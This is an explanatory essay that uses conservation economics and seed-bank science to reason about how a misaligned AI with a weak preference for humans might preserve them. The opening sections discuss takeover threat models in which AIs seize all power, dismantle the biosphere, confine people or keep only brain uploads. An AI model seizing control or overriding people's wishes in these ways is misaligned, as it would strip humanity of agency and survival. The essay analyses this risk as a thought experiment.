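# Seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding as evidence of how an AI with a weak preference for humans might keep them

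## Why conservation is used to predict how an AI would treat humans

People can try to save a species from extinction by protecting its habitat, breeding a small group in captivity, or storing frozen seeds, cells, eggs, sperm or embryos. Keeping a species in its natural habitat is called in situ conservation. Keeping it, or material from it, anywhere else is called ex situ conservation, which includes zoos, botanic gardens, seed vaults and liquid nitrogen tanks.

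Some writers on artificial intelligence treat conservation as a precedent for how an AI would treat humans. They imagine an AI, or a group of AIs, that holds nearly all power on Earth and cares slightly about humans. Humans are in a similar position with chimpanzees and sloths, so what humans have done for other species might indicate what the AI would do for humans. On the hopeful reading, the AI would preserve humans as humans preserve endangered animals. The worry is that it would do so with as few resources as humans often use.

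### The hope and the worry

Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, cited conservation as a reason to hope an AI would preserve humans in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Elon Musk*. Patel had pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without enlarging the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to make protected zones for them. He added that by eliminating humanity, an AI would gain very few extra robots or solar cells and lose the chance to see how humans develop. When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best case, Musk said he hoped for an AI that would help human civilisation expand, though he did not think humans would control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

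Musk drew a darker lesson from the same animals in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said that *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates and pushed them into very small habitats, which is why so few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. The two lessons are compatible, since people let chimpanzees survive in reserves but have taken most of their habitat.

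Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss horses on a page of the book's online supplement titled *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* After the car arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and others had owners who loved them. The species was never in danger, but a fall of that size among humans would be the worst event in history. A prediction that an AI would "preserve humans" could therefore be true even if most of the eight billion people now alive died.

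An AI could conserve humans by keeping only a small number of them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that conserving three-toed sloths would take a few thousand of them, not a billion. An AI that wanted humans as a hedge against some later discovery could likewise keep a small but genetically viable group. Zoos already do this with managed populations, small captive groups bred to a plan meant to limit genetic loss. Or the AI might keep no living people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI that valued humans as relics might preserve their brains, or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. An AI's curiosity about humans would not protect them either. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* points out, in answer to Musk, that many scientists are curious about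 fruit flies and that the flies usually fare badly as a result.

A *weak preference* is a real preference on which its holder will spend only a small share of its resources. For example, someone who gives ten pounds a year to a gorilla charity, but would not give a thousand, has a weak preference for helping gorillas. A *misaligned AI* is an AI whose aims conflict with what its developers intended. An *upload* is a scan of a person's brain that is either run on a computer or only stored there.

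In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and that their industry is expanding fast enough to boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart. AIs with a very small motivation to keep humans alive might spare the Earth. They might also wreck it and house people in shelters, or scan people's brains and keep the uploads. Sparing the Earth would require the AIs to give up the most, and keeping only uploads the least. The three options resemble preserving a habitat, keeping animals in captivity and freezing their cells, in that order, though a frozen cell is more like an upload that is stored but never run.

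### The argument in five premises

The pessimistic form of the comparison needs five premises:

1. People's concern for other species is modest.
2. Several different outcomes count as preserving a species.
3. Those outcomes differ greatly in cost.
4. People choose the cheap ones.
5. An AI with a modest concern for humans would choose likewise.

If all five hold, humans should expect the enclosure or the freezer.

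People's concern for other species does seem modest. Ecological preservation often loses when it conflicts with another goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of their supplement. The concern is also selective. People rally to save the panda, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice. An average level of concern for "species" may therefore hide a great deal of concern for a few and almost none for the rest, so anyone predicting how an AI would treat humans would have to say which kind of species humans would be to it.

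What counts as preservation depends partly on the law, which takes a broad view. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty, defines biological diversity to include diversity "within species, between species and of ecosystems". A freezer can hold some of the diversity within a species but not the ecosystem. The treaty also counts genetic resources and parts of organisms among the "biological resources" that have actual or potential value for humanity, so it covers a vial of cells as well as a forest.

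The treaty, as quoted in Global InCH's *in situ*, defines in situ conditions as those in which genetic resources exist within ecosystems and natural habitats. For domesticated or cultivated species, they are the surroundings in which the species developed its distinctive properties. Humans fit the clause about domesticated species better than the one about wild species, because what is distinctive about people developed largely in the company of other people. The human counterpart of habitat would therefore be working societies on Earth, and a sealed shelter would count as captivity even if it had good air and food.

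The ranking of preservation methods by cost is the least contested step in the argument. The size of the cost differences is a separate question, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

The argument is most open to challenge in its claim that people choose the cheap outcomes through *substitution*, meaning that they accept storage or captivity in place of protecting the wild population. Governments have formally agreed to do otherwise. *Article 9. Ex-situ Conservation* of the Convention on Biological Diversity requires states to take ex situ measures "predominantly for the purpose of complementing in-situ measures". The qualifier "as far as possible and as appropriate" gives them wide discretion, and a treaty is poor evidence of what its parties do. Still, the wording shows that its drafters did not regard seed banks as a replacement for wild habitat.

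*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what AIs might leave to humanity, gives a rival account of why species disappear. It argues that the species now under pressure are those that are hard to preserve, because people do not know what they are doing to the species, cannot coordinate to stop, or would have to tolerate damage that the species does. On this account, people with a modest concern for a species will leave it in the wild if that is easy but lose it if that is hard. The same extinctions then support a different forecast for an AI, because it may not face the same difficulties in preserving humans.

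The last step applies this reasoning about people to AIs, which might have no such concern or one that works quite differently. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection to the whole hope that AIs would preserve humans. Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have argued over whether AIs would be even slightly "nice" to humans, as humans are to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"* (2024) summarises their dispute. One participant in that discussion expects competition among AIs to erode very small amounts of caring.

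### A rule for choosing among the options

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth does not follow from them. A shopper who cares only modestly about coffee may still pass over the cheapest jar, because a better one costs just a few pence more and the cheapest barely tastes of coffee. To predict which jar the shopper will buy, we need to know both the price difference and how bad the cheapest jar is.

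A simple rule brings these quantities together. Write *s* for an option, such as storage or habitat protection. The chooser picks the *s* for which

*w* × *V*(*s*) − *c*(*s*)

is largest. Here *w* is the strength of the concern. *V*(*s*) is how fully the option meets that concern, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The last term, *c*(*s*), is the cost, including the *opportunity cost*: what the chooser gives up by not using the land or other resources for something else. Since *w* and *c* are in the same units, *w* is also the most that the chooser would pay to have the concern met in full, and a preference is weak when *w* is small beside everything the chooser has. Doing nothing meets none of the concern and costs nothing, so it scores 0, and any option with a score below 0 loses to letting the species go.

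The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | *V* | Cost | Score at *w* = 10 | Score at *w* = 20 | Score at *w* = 10, all costs a thousand times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 0.3 | 0.5 | **2.5** | 5.5 | 2.9995 |
| Captivity | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4.997 |
| Habitat | 1 | 9 | 1 | **11** | **9.991** |

When *w* is 10, the chooser picks storage. This is the case pessimists have in mind. The chooser cares, and would even spend resources on habitat if storage were unavailable, but storage gives it better value for those resources.

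Doubling the concern to 20 reverses the result. Habitat costs 8.5 more than storage and meets 0.7 more of the concern, so the chooser prefers habitat once *w* exceeds 8.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 12.1. Storage is worth its cost only if *w* exceeds 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7. Below that, the chooser lets the species die out.

At these costs, captivity is never the best option, whatever the value of *w*. Moving from storage to captivity costs 12.5 for each unit of *V* gained, while moving from captivity to habitat costs only 12, so anyone who prefers captivity to storage will prefer habitat to both. If captivity cost 2 instead of 3, it would be the best option for every *w* between 7.5 and 14. Moderate concern therefore doesn't automatically lead to the intermediate option, and a small change in that option's cost can determine whether it is ever chosen.

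In the last column, the chooser cares exactly as much as in the first case, and habitat wins easily. Only the ratio of *w* to the costs affects the ranking, so if every cost falls a thousandfold, a weak preference produces the same ranking as one a thousand times stronger would at the original costs.

Now suppose storage met the concern as fully as habitat does, with a *V* of 1. Storage would score *w* − 0.5 and habitat *w* − 9, so storage would come out 8.5 ahead at any strength of concern, and caring more would not help the wild population. For example, a collector who only wants the genome on file will buy a freezer, and stronger interest will lead them to buy a better freezer rather than protect habitat.

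The prediction therefore depends on the resources each option takes and on what the chooser counts as preservation. With *w* at 10 and the original resource figures, the chooser prefers storage if it satisfies more than a quarter of the concern. If every option takes a thousandth of the resources, storage has to satisfy more than 99.9 percent of it. As the resources needed fall, the prediction comes to depend almost entirely on whether the chooser sees any difference between the stored thing and the living one.

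For an AI, *c* might be very small. Greenblatt guesses that sparing the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that the AIs would eventually reach, and Christiano, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), concludes from similar figures that even tiny preferences would decide the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede that humans may so often sacrifice conservation to other goals only because their technology is limited. But *c* could be large even if the share of resources is small, because a billionth of an enormous total is a great deal of matter and energy. For an AI that valued its last galaxy as highly as its first, the Earth's *c* could be far above its *w*.

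It is harder to guess what would satisfy the concern. The three options in the table may make humans' prospects look better than they are, because they leave out everything else the AI could make. If an AI likes symmetry, for example, humans are symmetrical, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that the AI could arrange their atoms more symmetrically. Under the rule, some fourth option would then have a higher *V* than living humans.

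The fourth option might also be altered humans. Some wasps and flies lay their eggs in living prey, and the larvae eat their way out. If the technology existed, many people would rather re-engineer these insects to cause less pain than preserve them as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that similarly edits music or loneliness out of people. If the AI's concern works like that, falling prices aren't reassuring, because they would make the editing affordable too.

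The *V* in the rule is always the chooser's own. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI uploads people who would not accept this on reflection, and many people would agree. Their view changes the AI's choice only if the AI cares about what humans want. Nobody has had to decide whether such views matter in the case of sloths, because sloths have no opinion about how they are preserved.

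## How much people care about species, and which ones

To predict whether people will pay for a freezer, an enclosure or a habitat, we need an estimate of *w*, the most they would pay to have their concern for a species met in full. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by looking at what governments and charities spend. Both methods also show whether the concern depends on the number of animals saved, the danger they are in, or how much people like them.

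### What people say they would pay

The survival of the whooping crane has no market price, so economists use surveys to estimate its value. In a *contingent valuation* survey, the researcher describes a programme that would protect a species and asks what the respondent would pay for it, typically through higher prices or taxes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* explains. Some surveys let people name any sum, while others propose a sum and ask for a yes or no. The answers can include *nonuse value*, which is what a species is worth to someone who will never watch, hunt or eat it.

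Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, collected 67 estimates from 31 American studies. These are some of their averages for yearly payments, in 2006 dollars:

| Animal | Stated payment per household per year |
|---|---|
| Salmon and steelhead trout | $81 |
| Spotted owl | $65 |
| Whooping crane | $56 |
| Sea otter | $40 |
| Bald eagle | $39 |
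| Gray whale | $35 |
| Sea turtle | $19 |
| Woodpecker | $16 |
| Striped shiner (a small fish) | $8 |

Surveys elsewhere also find sums that are small relative to household income but well above zero. *The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019) analysed 109 estimates from 19 countries and found an average of $414 per household, after converting any future payments into a single sum today. People will also pay for habitat they may never see. In *Multi-country willingness to pay for transborder migratory species conservation* (2019), households in Canada, Mexico and the United States offered most for duck habitat in their own country, but substantial amounts for habitat in the other two. However, averages can hide a large group who would give nothing. In *What are Canadians willing to pay for bird habitat conservation* (2025), almost a third of the 2,324 Canadians surveyed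 were willing to make a one-time donation.

People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, and found a median overstatement of 35 percent. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* attributes the gap to the pleasure people take in seeing themselves as someone who does the right thing, which a survey lets them have without paying. The gap is very large in some studies and absent in others, so there is no standard discount to apply to stated sums.

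A bigger problem is that the answers, added up across species, come to more than most people could pay. The yearly figures in Richardson and Loomis, which cover 17 animals and groups, total $822 per household. According to *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species* (Brown and Flesher, 2024), the United States has listed more than 1,700 species as threatened or endangered. At the same average, protecting them all would cost each household about $82,000 a year, which is more than most American households earned in 2006. Nobody in these surveys was offering that much, since each respondent was thinking about one species, or a few, and had not yet paid for the rest. The answers are therefore a poor guide to what people would spend on species in general.

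### An experiment with 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds

The best-known test of these surveys followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected the government to use a contingent valuation survey to put a price on the damage, and paid economists at the Research Triangle Institute to find out whether such surveys were accurate. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues published the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992).

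Researchers gave questionnaires to 1,205 people in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read that ducks and other waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, one of the main migration routes across the United States. A new regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, which would raise prices for consumers. Respondents then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. They were also told that these numbers were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway.

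The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. On average, respondents offered 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

Exxon had an interest in this result because it made the surveys look useless as a basis for damages. Desvousges later wrote that the team had designed the bird questionnaire expecting it to pass such a simple test, and was surprised when it didn't. The statistics are a better reason for caution. After data cleaning, each group had fewer than 290 usable answers, ranging from nothing to $1,000 or more. The team also estimated averages that allowed for differences between respondents. One model gave $59, $59 and $71. Another gave $81, $80 and $123, with the 200,000-bird figure higher than the others at the lenient 10 percent significance level. The experiment therefore shows that a hundredfold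 increase in birds had a small effect rather than none, raising the amount people offered by roughly a tenth to a half.

Respondents' attitudes and hunting experience mattered more. In the 2,000-bird group, people who thought any waterfowl death was a serious problem offered about $62 more than others, and people who had hunted waterfowl offered about $112 more, other things being equal.

A companion experiment on oil spills had similar results. Shoppers who could name their own sum offered more, on average, to deal with small spills alone than with all spills. Only 3 percent of them named $1,000 or more, but when the researchers proposed $1,000 to other shoppers, 34 percent said yes. It is hard to believe that both figures reflect what shoppers would pay.

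### Moral satisfaction or a badly designed survey

One explanation comes from *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992), which argues that people who answer these surveys are paying for moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" of contributing to a worthy cause. If saving 2,000 birds gives them much the same glow as saving 200,000, they will offer much the same amount for either. The paper cites a survey in which Toronto residents said they would pay only slightly more tax to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to protect the fish in one small part of the province.

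In *Economic preferences or attitude expressions*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) proposed a related account, that people use dollar answers to express attitudes. On this view, someone who writes "$80" roughly means "I am strongly in favour", but the form only accepts dollars. This fits the bird experiment well, where answers followed people's attitudes more closely than the number of birds.

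The economist Richard Carson replied that the fault lay in the surveys. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reexamined Kahneman's original graph of the Toronto results and found that people would pay about 50 percent more for all of Ontario's lakes. Neither of Kahneman's papers had reported a statistical test of the difference. Carson also assembled more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same good, after critics had said that few such tests existed. He concluded that insensitivity to quantity occurs but that good survey design and testing can generally avoid it.

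A survey can go wrong if respondents doubt that the programme will deliver what it promises, or take a small, vaguely described programme to stand for a large one. They may also make reasonable inferences that the researcher didn't anticipate. Suppose one group hears that buying a forest will save five endangered species, and another hears that buying the same forest will save two of them. The second group may well conclude that the forest would save all five anyway, and offer the same amount as the first. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, has since pointed out in the foreword to Desvousges and colleagues that respondents in that study saw only one quantity, whereas shoppers usually compare several. People do respond more to quantity when they see the alternatives side by side. Kahneman had argued that earlier researchers missed the problem because they showed people the alternatives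 together, and a person who sees both numbers knows which answer ought to be larger.

Much of the dispute is about how large the difference should be. Carson holds that economic theory requires people to pay more for more of a good they want, but does not specify how much more. A 50 percent difference meets that standard, though it is far from proportionate if one programme covers a whole province and the other a small part of it. The argument has gone on for decades. Whitehead (2024) defended earlier criticisms of a 2015 study by Desvousges and two co-authors that tested whether the values people put on the parts of a programme add up to the value they put on the whole.

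The pooled evidence is more favorable to the surveys. Richardson and Loomis found that people said they would pay more for larger changes in an animal's population. In their preferred models, doubling the change raised the stated payment by 83 to 94 percent, which is nearly proportionate. Their simpler linear model showed a much weaker effect, with a household that did not visit the animals offering only about $5 more for a 100 percent change than for a 50 percent change. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, especially as the comparison is mostly between different surveys of different animals.

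Programmes in the pooled studies typically changed a population by at least a third or prevented its complete loss, whereas the nets in the bird experiment would have saved between 0.02 and 2 percent of the birds on the flyway. Someone who cared only about the species' survival could reasonably offer the same amount however many birds the nets saved, because none of the options would decide whether waterfowl survived. But that amount should have been very small, and the average was about $80. Someone who cared about each bird should have offered far more to save 200,000 than to save the smaller numbers. Neither kind of concern explains the answers, and moral satisfaction explains them better.

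Carson objects that economists should not ask why people would pay, provided they really would. That is reasonable for setting damages after an oil spill. But the motive matters a great deal for predicting what people will accept in place of wild animals, since a cheap programme may give them as much moral satisfaction as an expensive one.

### Where the money goes

Actual spending avoids the problem of hypothetical answers. Brown and Flesher put American government spending on threatened and endangered species at roughly $1.2 billion a year. That is around $9 for each of about 130 million households, less than a quarter of what households in the surveys said they would pay for the bald eagle alone. Taxpayers did not choose this figure directly, and it leaves out private donations, but it suggests that when a budget also has to cover everything else, people may spend far less on species than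 they say they would.

Metrick and Weitzman (1996), *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, found that "visceral" characteristics influenced the American government's spending on species much more than "scientific" ones did. The visceral characteristics included physical size and whether people regard the animal as a higher form of life. The scientific ones included degree of endangerment and taxonomic uniqueness (how few close relatives a species has). In *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman describe how economists think a limited budget should be divided: by how distinctive a species is, how much danger it is in, and what it would cost to improve its chances.

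Part of this reflects differences in what species need. A bear needs more land than a salamander, so a government that cared equally about both would still spend more on the bear. Such needs explain less well which species the government puts on the official list. Metrick and Weitzman studied those decisions too, and *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* later confirmed that non-scientific factors strongly affect which species get listed. Officials do give some weight to danger. The Fish and Wildlife Service ranks listed species by threat, potential for recovery and distinctness, and Restani and Marzluff, in *Conservation Under the Endangered Species Act*, found that spending on 179 land vertebrates correlated with those ranks.

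Cannicci, Guénard and colleagues (2025) found the same preference for certain animals worldwide in a much larger study, *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, which covered about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. Vertebrates received 82.9 percent of the money, plants and invertebrates 6.6 percent each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2 percent. Large species such as elephants and rhinoceroses make up a third of mammal species but received 86 percent of the funding for mammals. Seven species of marine turtle received 87 percent of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand reptile species are threatened.

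Funding matched extinction risk poorly. Nearly a third of the money went to species that are not threatened, while almost 94 percent of threatened species received nothing, according to Cannicci and colleagues. Some of those species may have benefited from projects aimed at something else, as a snail does when its forest is protected. Only 53 percent of the funding was for single species, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. Still, higher costs for large animals cannot explain why so many small ones got no project of their own.

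The projects in this study totaled $1.93 billion over 25 years, or about $77 million a year. The University of Hong Kong's press release, *Who Gets the Lion's Share* (2025), compares this with 0.3 percent of NASA's annual budget. But the American government alone spends about 15 times as much each year on its own listed species, so the study covers only part of the world's spending. It is better evidence of how funders choose between species than of how much people care about species overall.

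In the American figures, usefulness seems to attract money to a species, as good looks do for the panda. Almost half of the $1.2 billion goes to just two kinds of fish, salmon and steelhead trout, which people catch, sell and eat. The surveys show the same thing. In the models that Richardson and Loomis preferred, people offered 115 to 180 percent more for charismatic animals such as large mammals, but being a fish raised the offer by nearly as much. Species that people can use in some way, if only by watching them, attracted about $40 more than species with nonuse value only. By contrast, in the studies that stated how much danger the animal was in, people did not offer significantly different amounts for "threatened" animals and those in the more serious "endangered" category.

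Lawmakers almost certainly know about the imbalance. Congress receives a yearly report on this spending and uses it to compare how the money is distributed across species, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered Species Act Regulations and Policies*.

### How much of the concern a token can satisfy

We can roughly estimate *V*, the share of the concern that an option satisfies, from the bird experiment. Suppose that saving 200,000 birds would satisfy the concern completely. Judging by what people offered to pay, saving 2,000 birds would then satisfy between two-thirds and nine-tenths of it, depending on which set of averages we use. A chooser with values like these would almost always pick the smallest programme available. But respondents in the pooled surveys offered substantially more for larger changes to a population. A token programme therefore seems to satisfy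 the concern best when every option on offer is small relative to the species, or when nobody mentions a larger one.

Neither kind of evidence shows that people would accept frozen cells or a captive group in place of wild animals. The bird programmes all saved wild birds, though in different numbers. A person who is as happy to save 2,000 ducks as 200,000 might still not accept frozen duck cells as a substitute for living ducks.

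The evidence is clearer about which species people care about. People do care about species as such, since American law protects plants and insects that few voters could name. But this concern attracts little money, and most of the remaining money goes to species that are large, familiar or useful. Funders have not paid for any preservation, cheap or expensive, of the great majority of threatened species, so they have not had to choose between the two.

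## Seed banks and frozen animal cells

For people who want living plants or animals, not just a record of them, the *V* of frozen storage (how fully it meets their concern) can't exceed the chance they see of a successful revival. If *V* is 0.3, they must think there is at least a 30% chance that somebody will one day turn the frozen material back into a thriving population.

The chance of growing a living organism from frozen material is much higher for seeds than for animal cells. Genebanks, which store crop seeds for breeders and farmers, routinely grow plants from frozen seed. Cloning from frozen cells has added a few individuals to animal species that still exist, but it has never restored an animal species on its own.

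### How a seed bank works

Many plants make seeds that can survive a long dry season, and seed banks rely on this. Botanists call these seeds *orthodox*, meaning they tolerate drying to about 5 percent water and then freezing.

Collectors gather seeds from many plants, since the seeds of any one plant carry only a fraction of the population's genetic variety. Staff clean the seeds and leave them for weeks in a cool, very dry room. As a seed loses water, the contents of its cells thicken into something like glass, and the chemical reactions that age it slow greatly. Drying also makes freezing safe, because too little water remains to form damaging ice crystals. Staff then seal the seeds in foil packets or jars and keep them at about −18 °C, the temperature of a household freezer.

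Frozen seeds still age, and a dead seed looks much like a live one. So every few years, seed bank staff take out a sample, lay it on damp paper and count how many seeds sprout. The genebank standards of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommend regrowing a crop sample once its germination rate falls below 85 percent of the initial rate. To do this, staff sow some of the old seeds, keep the plants from crossing with neighbouring varieties, and harvest, dry and freeze the new seeds.

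Regrowing a seed sample takes land and labour, and it can lose rare gene variants. Suppose 2 percent of the copies of some gene in a rye sample are an unusual variant, and a seed bank regrows the sample from 50 plants. Each plant has two copies of the gene, so the chance that none carries the variant is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The bank takes that kind of risk ten times a century if it regrows its rye every ten years, but only once if the seeds last a hundred years.

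### How long dried seeds last

The standard way to predict the life of stored seeds comes from Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts, seed scientists at the University of Reading, who published it in *Improved equations for the prediction of seed longevity* (1980). We can write it in two lines:

*v* = *Ki* − *p* ÷ σ

log₁₀ σ = *KE* − *CW* × log₁₀ *m* − *CH* × *t* − *CQ* × *t*²

The first line gives *v*, the share of seeds still alive after *p* days in storage, in *probits*. A probit is one standard deviation from the middle of a bell curve, so 97.7 percent alive is 2 probits, 84.1 percent is 1 and 50 percent is 0. *Ki* is the value of *v* on the first day, which varies between batches of seeds. σ is the number of days in which viability falls by one probit.

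The second line shows how σ depends on storage conditions. *m* is the seeds' water content as a percentage of their weight, and *t* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. *KE*, *CW*, *CH* and *CQ* are constants for each species, which researchers estimate by storing seeds under various conditions and recording how quickly they die.

For barley, Ellis and Roberts found values of 9.983, 5.896, 0.040 and 0.000428. Barley dried to 5 percent water and kept at −18 °C therefore has

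log₁₀ σ = 9.983 − 5.896 × 0.699 − 0.040 × (−18) − 0.000428 × 324 = 6.443

which makes σ about 2.8 million days, or 7,600 years. If 97.7 percent of the seeds could sprout at the start, 84.1 percent could still sprout after all that time, and only then would the batch be nearing the point at which the standards call for regrowing it. The same calculation for other conditions shows how much of this comes from drying and how much from cold.

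| Water content | Temperature | Time for barley's viability to fall by one probit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 °C | 3.6 years |
| 10 percent | −18 °C | 128 years |
| 5 percent | 20 °C | 213 years |
| 5 percent | −18 °C | 7,600 years |

Halving the water content makes the seeds last about 60 times longer, while freezing them makes them last about 36 times longer. Drying needs no further electricity once the packet is sealed, so a power cut would not ruin a collection of barley. But a mammal cell in liquid nitrogen dies if nobody refills the tank.

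The figure of 7,600 years is an extrapolation. Researchers estimated the constants from seeds that died during experiments, mostly in warmer or damper conditions than a seed bank's, and nobody has seeds that have been frozen for thousands of years to check the prediction against. Survival also depends on the seeds' initial condition. If only 84.1 percent of a batch can sprout on the first day, that share would fall to 50 percent after one σ. Even with these uncertainties, barley seeds could easily outlast the institution that stores them.

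### Seeds that die when dried

Some plants shed *recalcitrant* seeds, which are still wet and ready to germinate at once. Drying damages the membranes and proteins in their cells, which lack the full set of protective substances that orthodox seeds build up as they ripen. Seed banks can't freeze them wet either, because ice would destroy the cells. Oaks produce recalcitrant seeds (*Seed banking not an option for over a third of threatened species*, 2018), as do cocoa and mango trees.

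Wyse, Dickie and Willis (2018), in *Seed banking not an option for many threatened plants*, estimated that 36 percent of plant species in the "critically endangered" category, the one closest to extinction, have recalcitrant seeds. Their estimates for the next two categories, "endangered" and "vulnerable", were 27 and 35 percent.

These figures are predictions, since nobody has tested the seeds of most rare plants. Wyse and Dickie had earlier built a statistical model from data on 17,539 species, listed by Gaworecki (2018). The model uses a plant's relatives, habitat and seed weight to predict whether its seeds will survive drying. Such a model can be wrong about a particular tree even when it predicts the overall share correctly.

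Governments had aimed to conserve 75 percent of threatened plant species outside their natural habitats by 2020. If 36 percent of the critically endangered species have seeds that cannot survive in a conventional bank, drying and freezing could conserve only 64 percent of that group, even if done perfectly. Wyse, Dickie and Willis concluded that the target could not be met without urgent investment in other techniques.

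Trees are especially difficult for seed banks. Wyse told the Science Media Centre that one in five of New Zealand's native trees and shrubs has recalcitrant seeds. The seeds of the kauri, a giant conifer, survive freezing but last no more than ten years in storage.

Botanists can sometimes get round the problem by cutting out the embryo, which is small enough to dry very quickly, and freezing it in liquid nitrogen. They later thaw it and grow a plant in a laboratory dish. This takes much more skill than sealing dried seeds in a foil packet, and a method that works for one species often fails for another. Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew's *New techniques needed to conserve seeds of many threatened species* describes plans for a general method and a dedicated facility. For now, the cheapest form of storage is unavailable for roughly a third of the most threatened plants.

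### The Svalbard Global Seed Vault

The best-known seed store, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, lies inside a mountain on the Norwegian Arctic island of Spitsbergen. The Norwegian government opened it in 2008 to hold backup samples from other genebanks, usually with a few hundred seeds in each. A June 2026 deposit brought the total to 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reported that 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples in October.

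The vault has room for 4.5 million samples. Genebanks sent 46,781 in 2025, according to NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank, which operates the vault. At that rate, the vault will take about another 65 years to fill.

The number of species is much smaller. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's website listed 6,536 in early 2026, an average of more than 200 samples per species. Rice and wheat each account for over 150,000 samples. The vault therefore mostly preserves variety within crops, such as an old wheat that resists a fungus or a barley that tolerates salt. Masud (2026) estimates in *Inside Svalbard* that the vault holds 40 to 50 percent of the world's unique agricultural seed collections. Governments pay for this mainly for food security, and few wild plants can offer them a comparable benefit.

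Norway spent about 45 million kroner, then roughly nine million dollars, on the original Svalbard seed vault. The surrounding permafrost is a few degrees below freezing, so the cooling machines only have to bring the rooms down from there to −18 °C. In 2016 meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel but did not reach the seeds. In 2018 the government proposed spending another 100 million kroner, more than twice the original cost, on a waterproof tunnel and other improvements.

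The vault has no permanent staff on site, and NordGen opens it about three times a year for deposits. Genebanks store their seeds there for free, but they pay to collect, dry and test them, and to regrow their stocks when the seeds age, so the low cost of running the vault depends on more expensive work elsewhere.

Institutions keep ownership of the seeds they deposit, as Xinhua explains in its Chinese-language report on the October deposit. Norway does not open the boxes, and only the depositor can ask for them back. This lets countries use the vault without giving Norway control of their seeds. It also means the seeds are of little use unless the depositor or a successor still exists and wants them.

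In the one large case so far, the depositor still existed. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas kept an important collection near Aleppo in Syria, including wheat, barley, lentils and their wild relatives from the region where people first farmed them. The center had sent copies of most of the collection to Svalbard before the civil war cut off its headquarters. It withdrew about 38,000 samples in 2015, and further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019 brought the total to more than 100,000. Its scientists regrew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco and began sending fresh copies to Svalbard in 2017.

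Storage worked exactly as planned in this case, but circumstances helped a lot. The scientists had survived, donors still funded them, and two countries gave them fields. Most of the plants were crops, so they needed no wild habitat.

In October 2026, Ukraine sent 773 samples to the vault, its first deposit since the Russian invasion of 2022. The country's main genebank is in Kharkiv, which has been heavily shelled.

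### Freezing and cloning animal cells

Animals have no equivalent of a seed that people can dry, store and later sow. Laboratories can freeze sperm, embryos and, with more difficulty, eggs, but these must come from a healthy animal of the right sex and age. Skin is much easier to get, because a pea-sized piece is enough and can come from an animal that has just died.

Technicians grow the skin cells in a dish until there are millions of them. They add a chemical that limits the growth of ice crystals, cool the cells by about one degree a minute and store them in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where chemical reactions practically stop. Cells thawed after decades in storage can start dividing again.

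The pathologist Kurt Benirschke began a collection of frozen animal cells in San Diego in 1975. Its name, the Frozen Zoo, is now also a general term for such collections. The San Diego collection now holds material from more than 10,000 animals of over a thousand species and subspecies.

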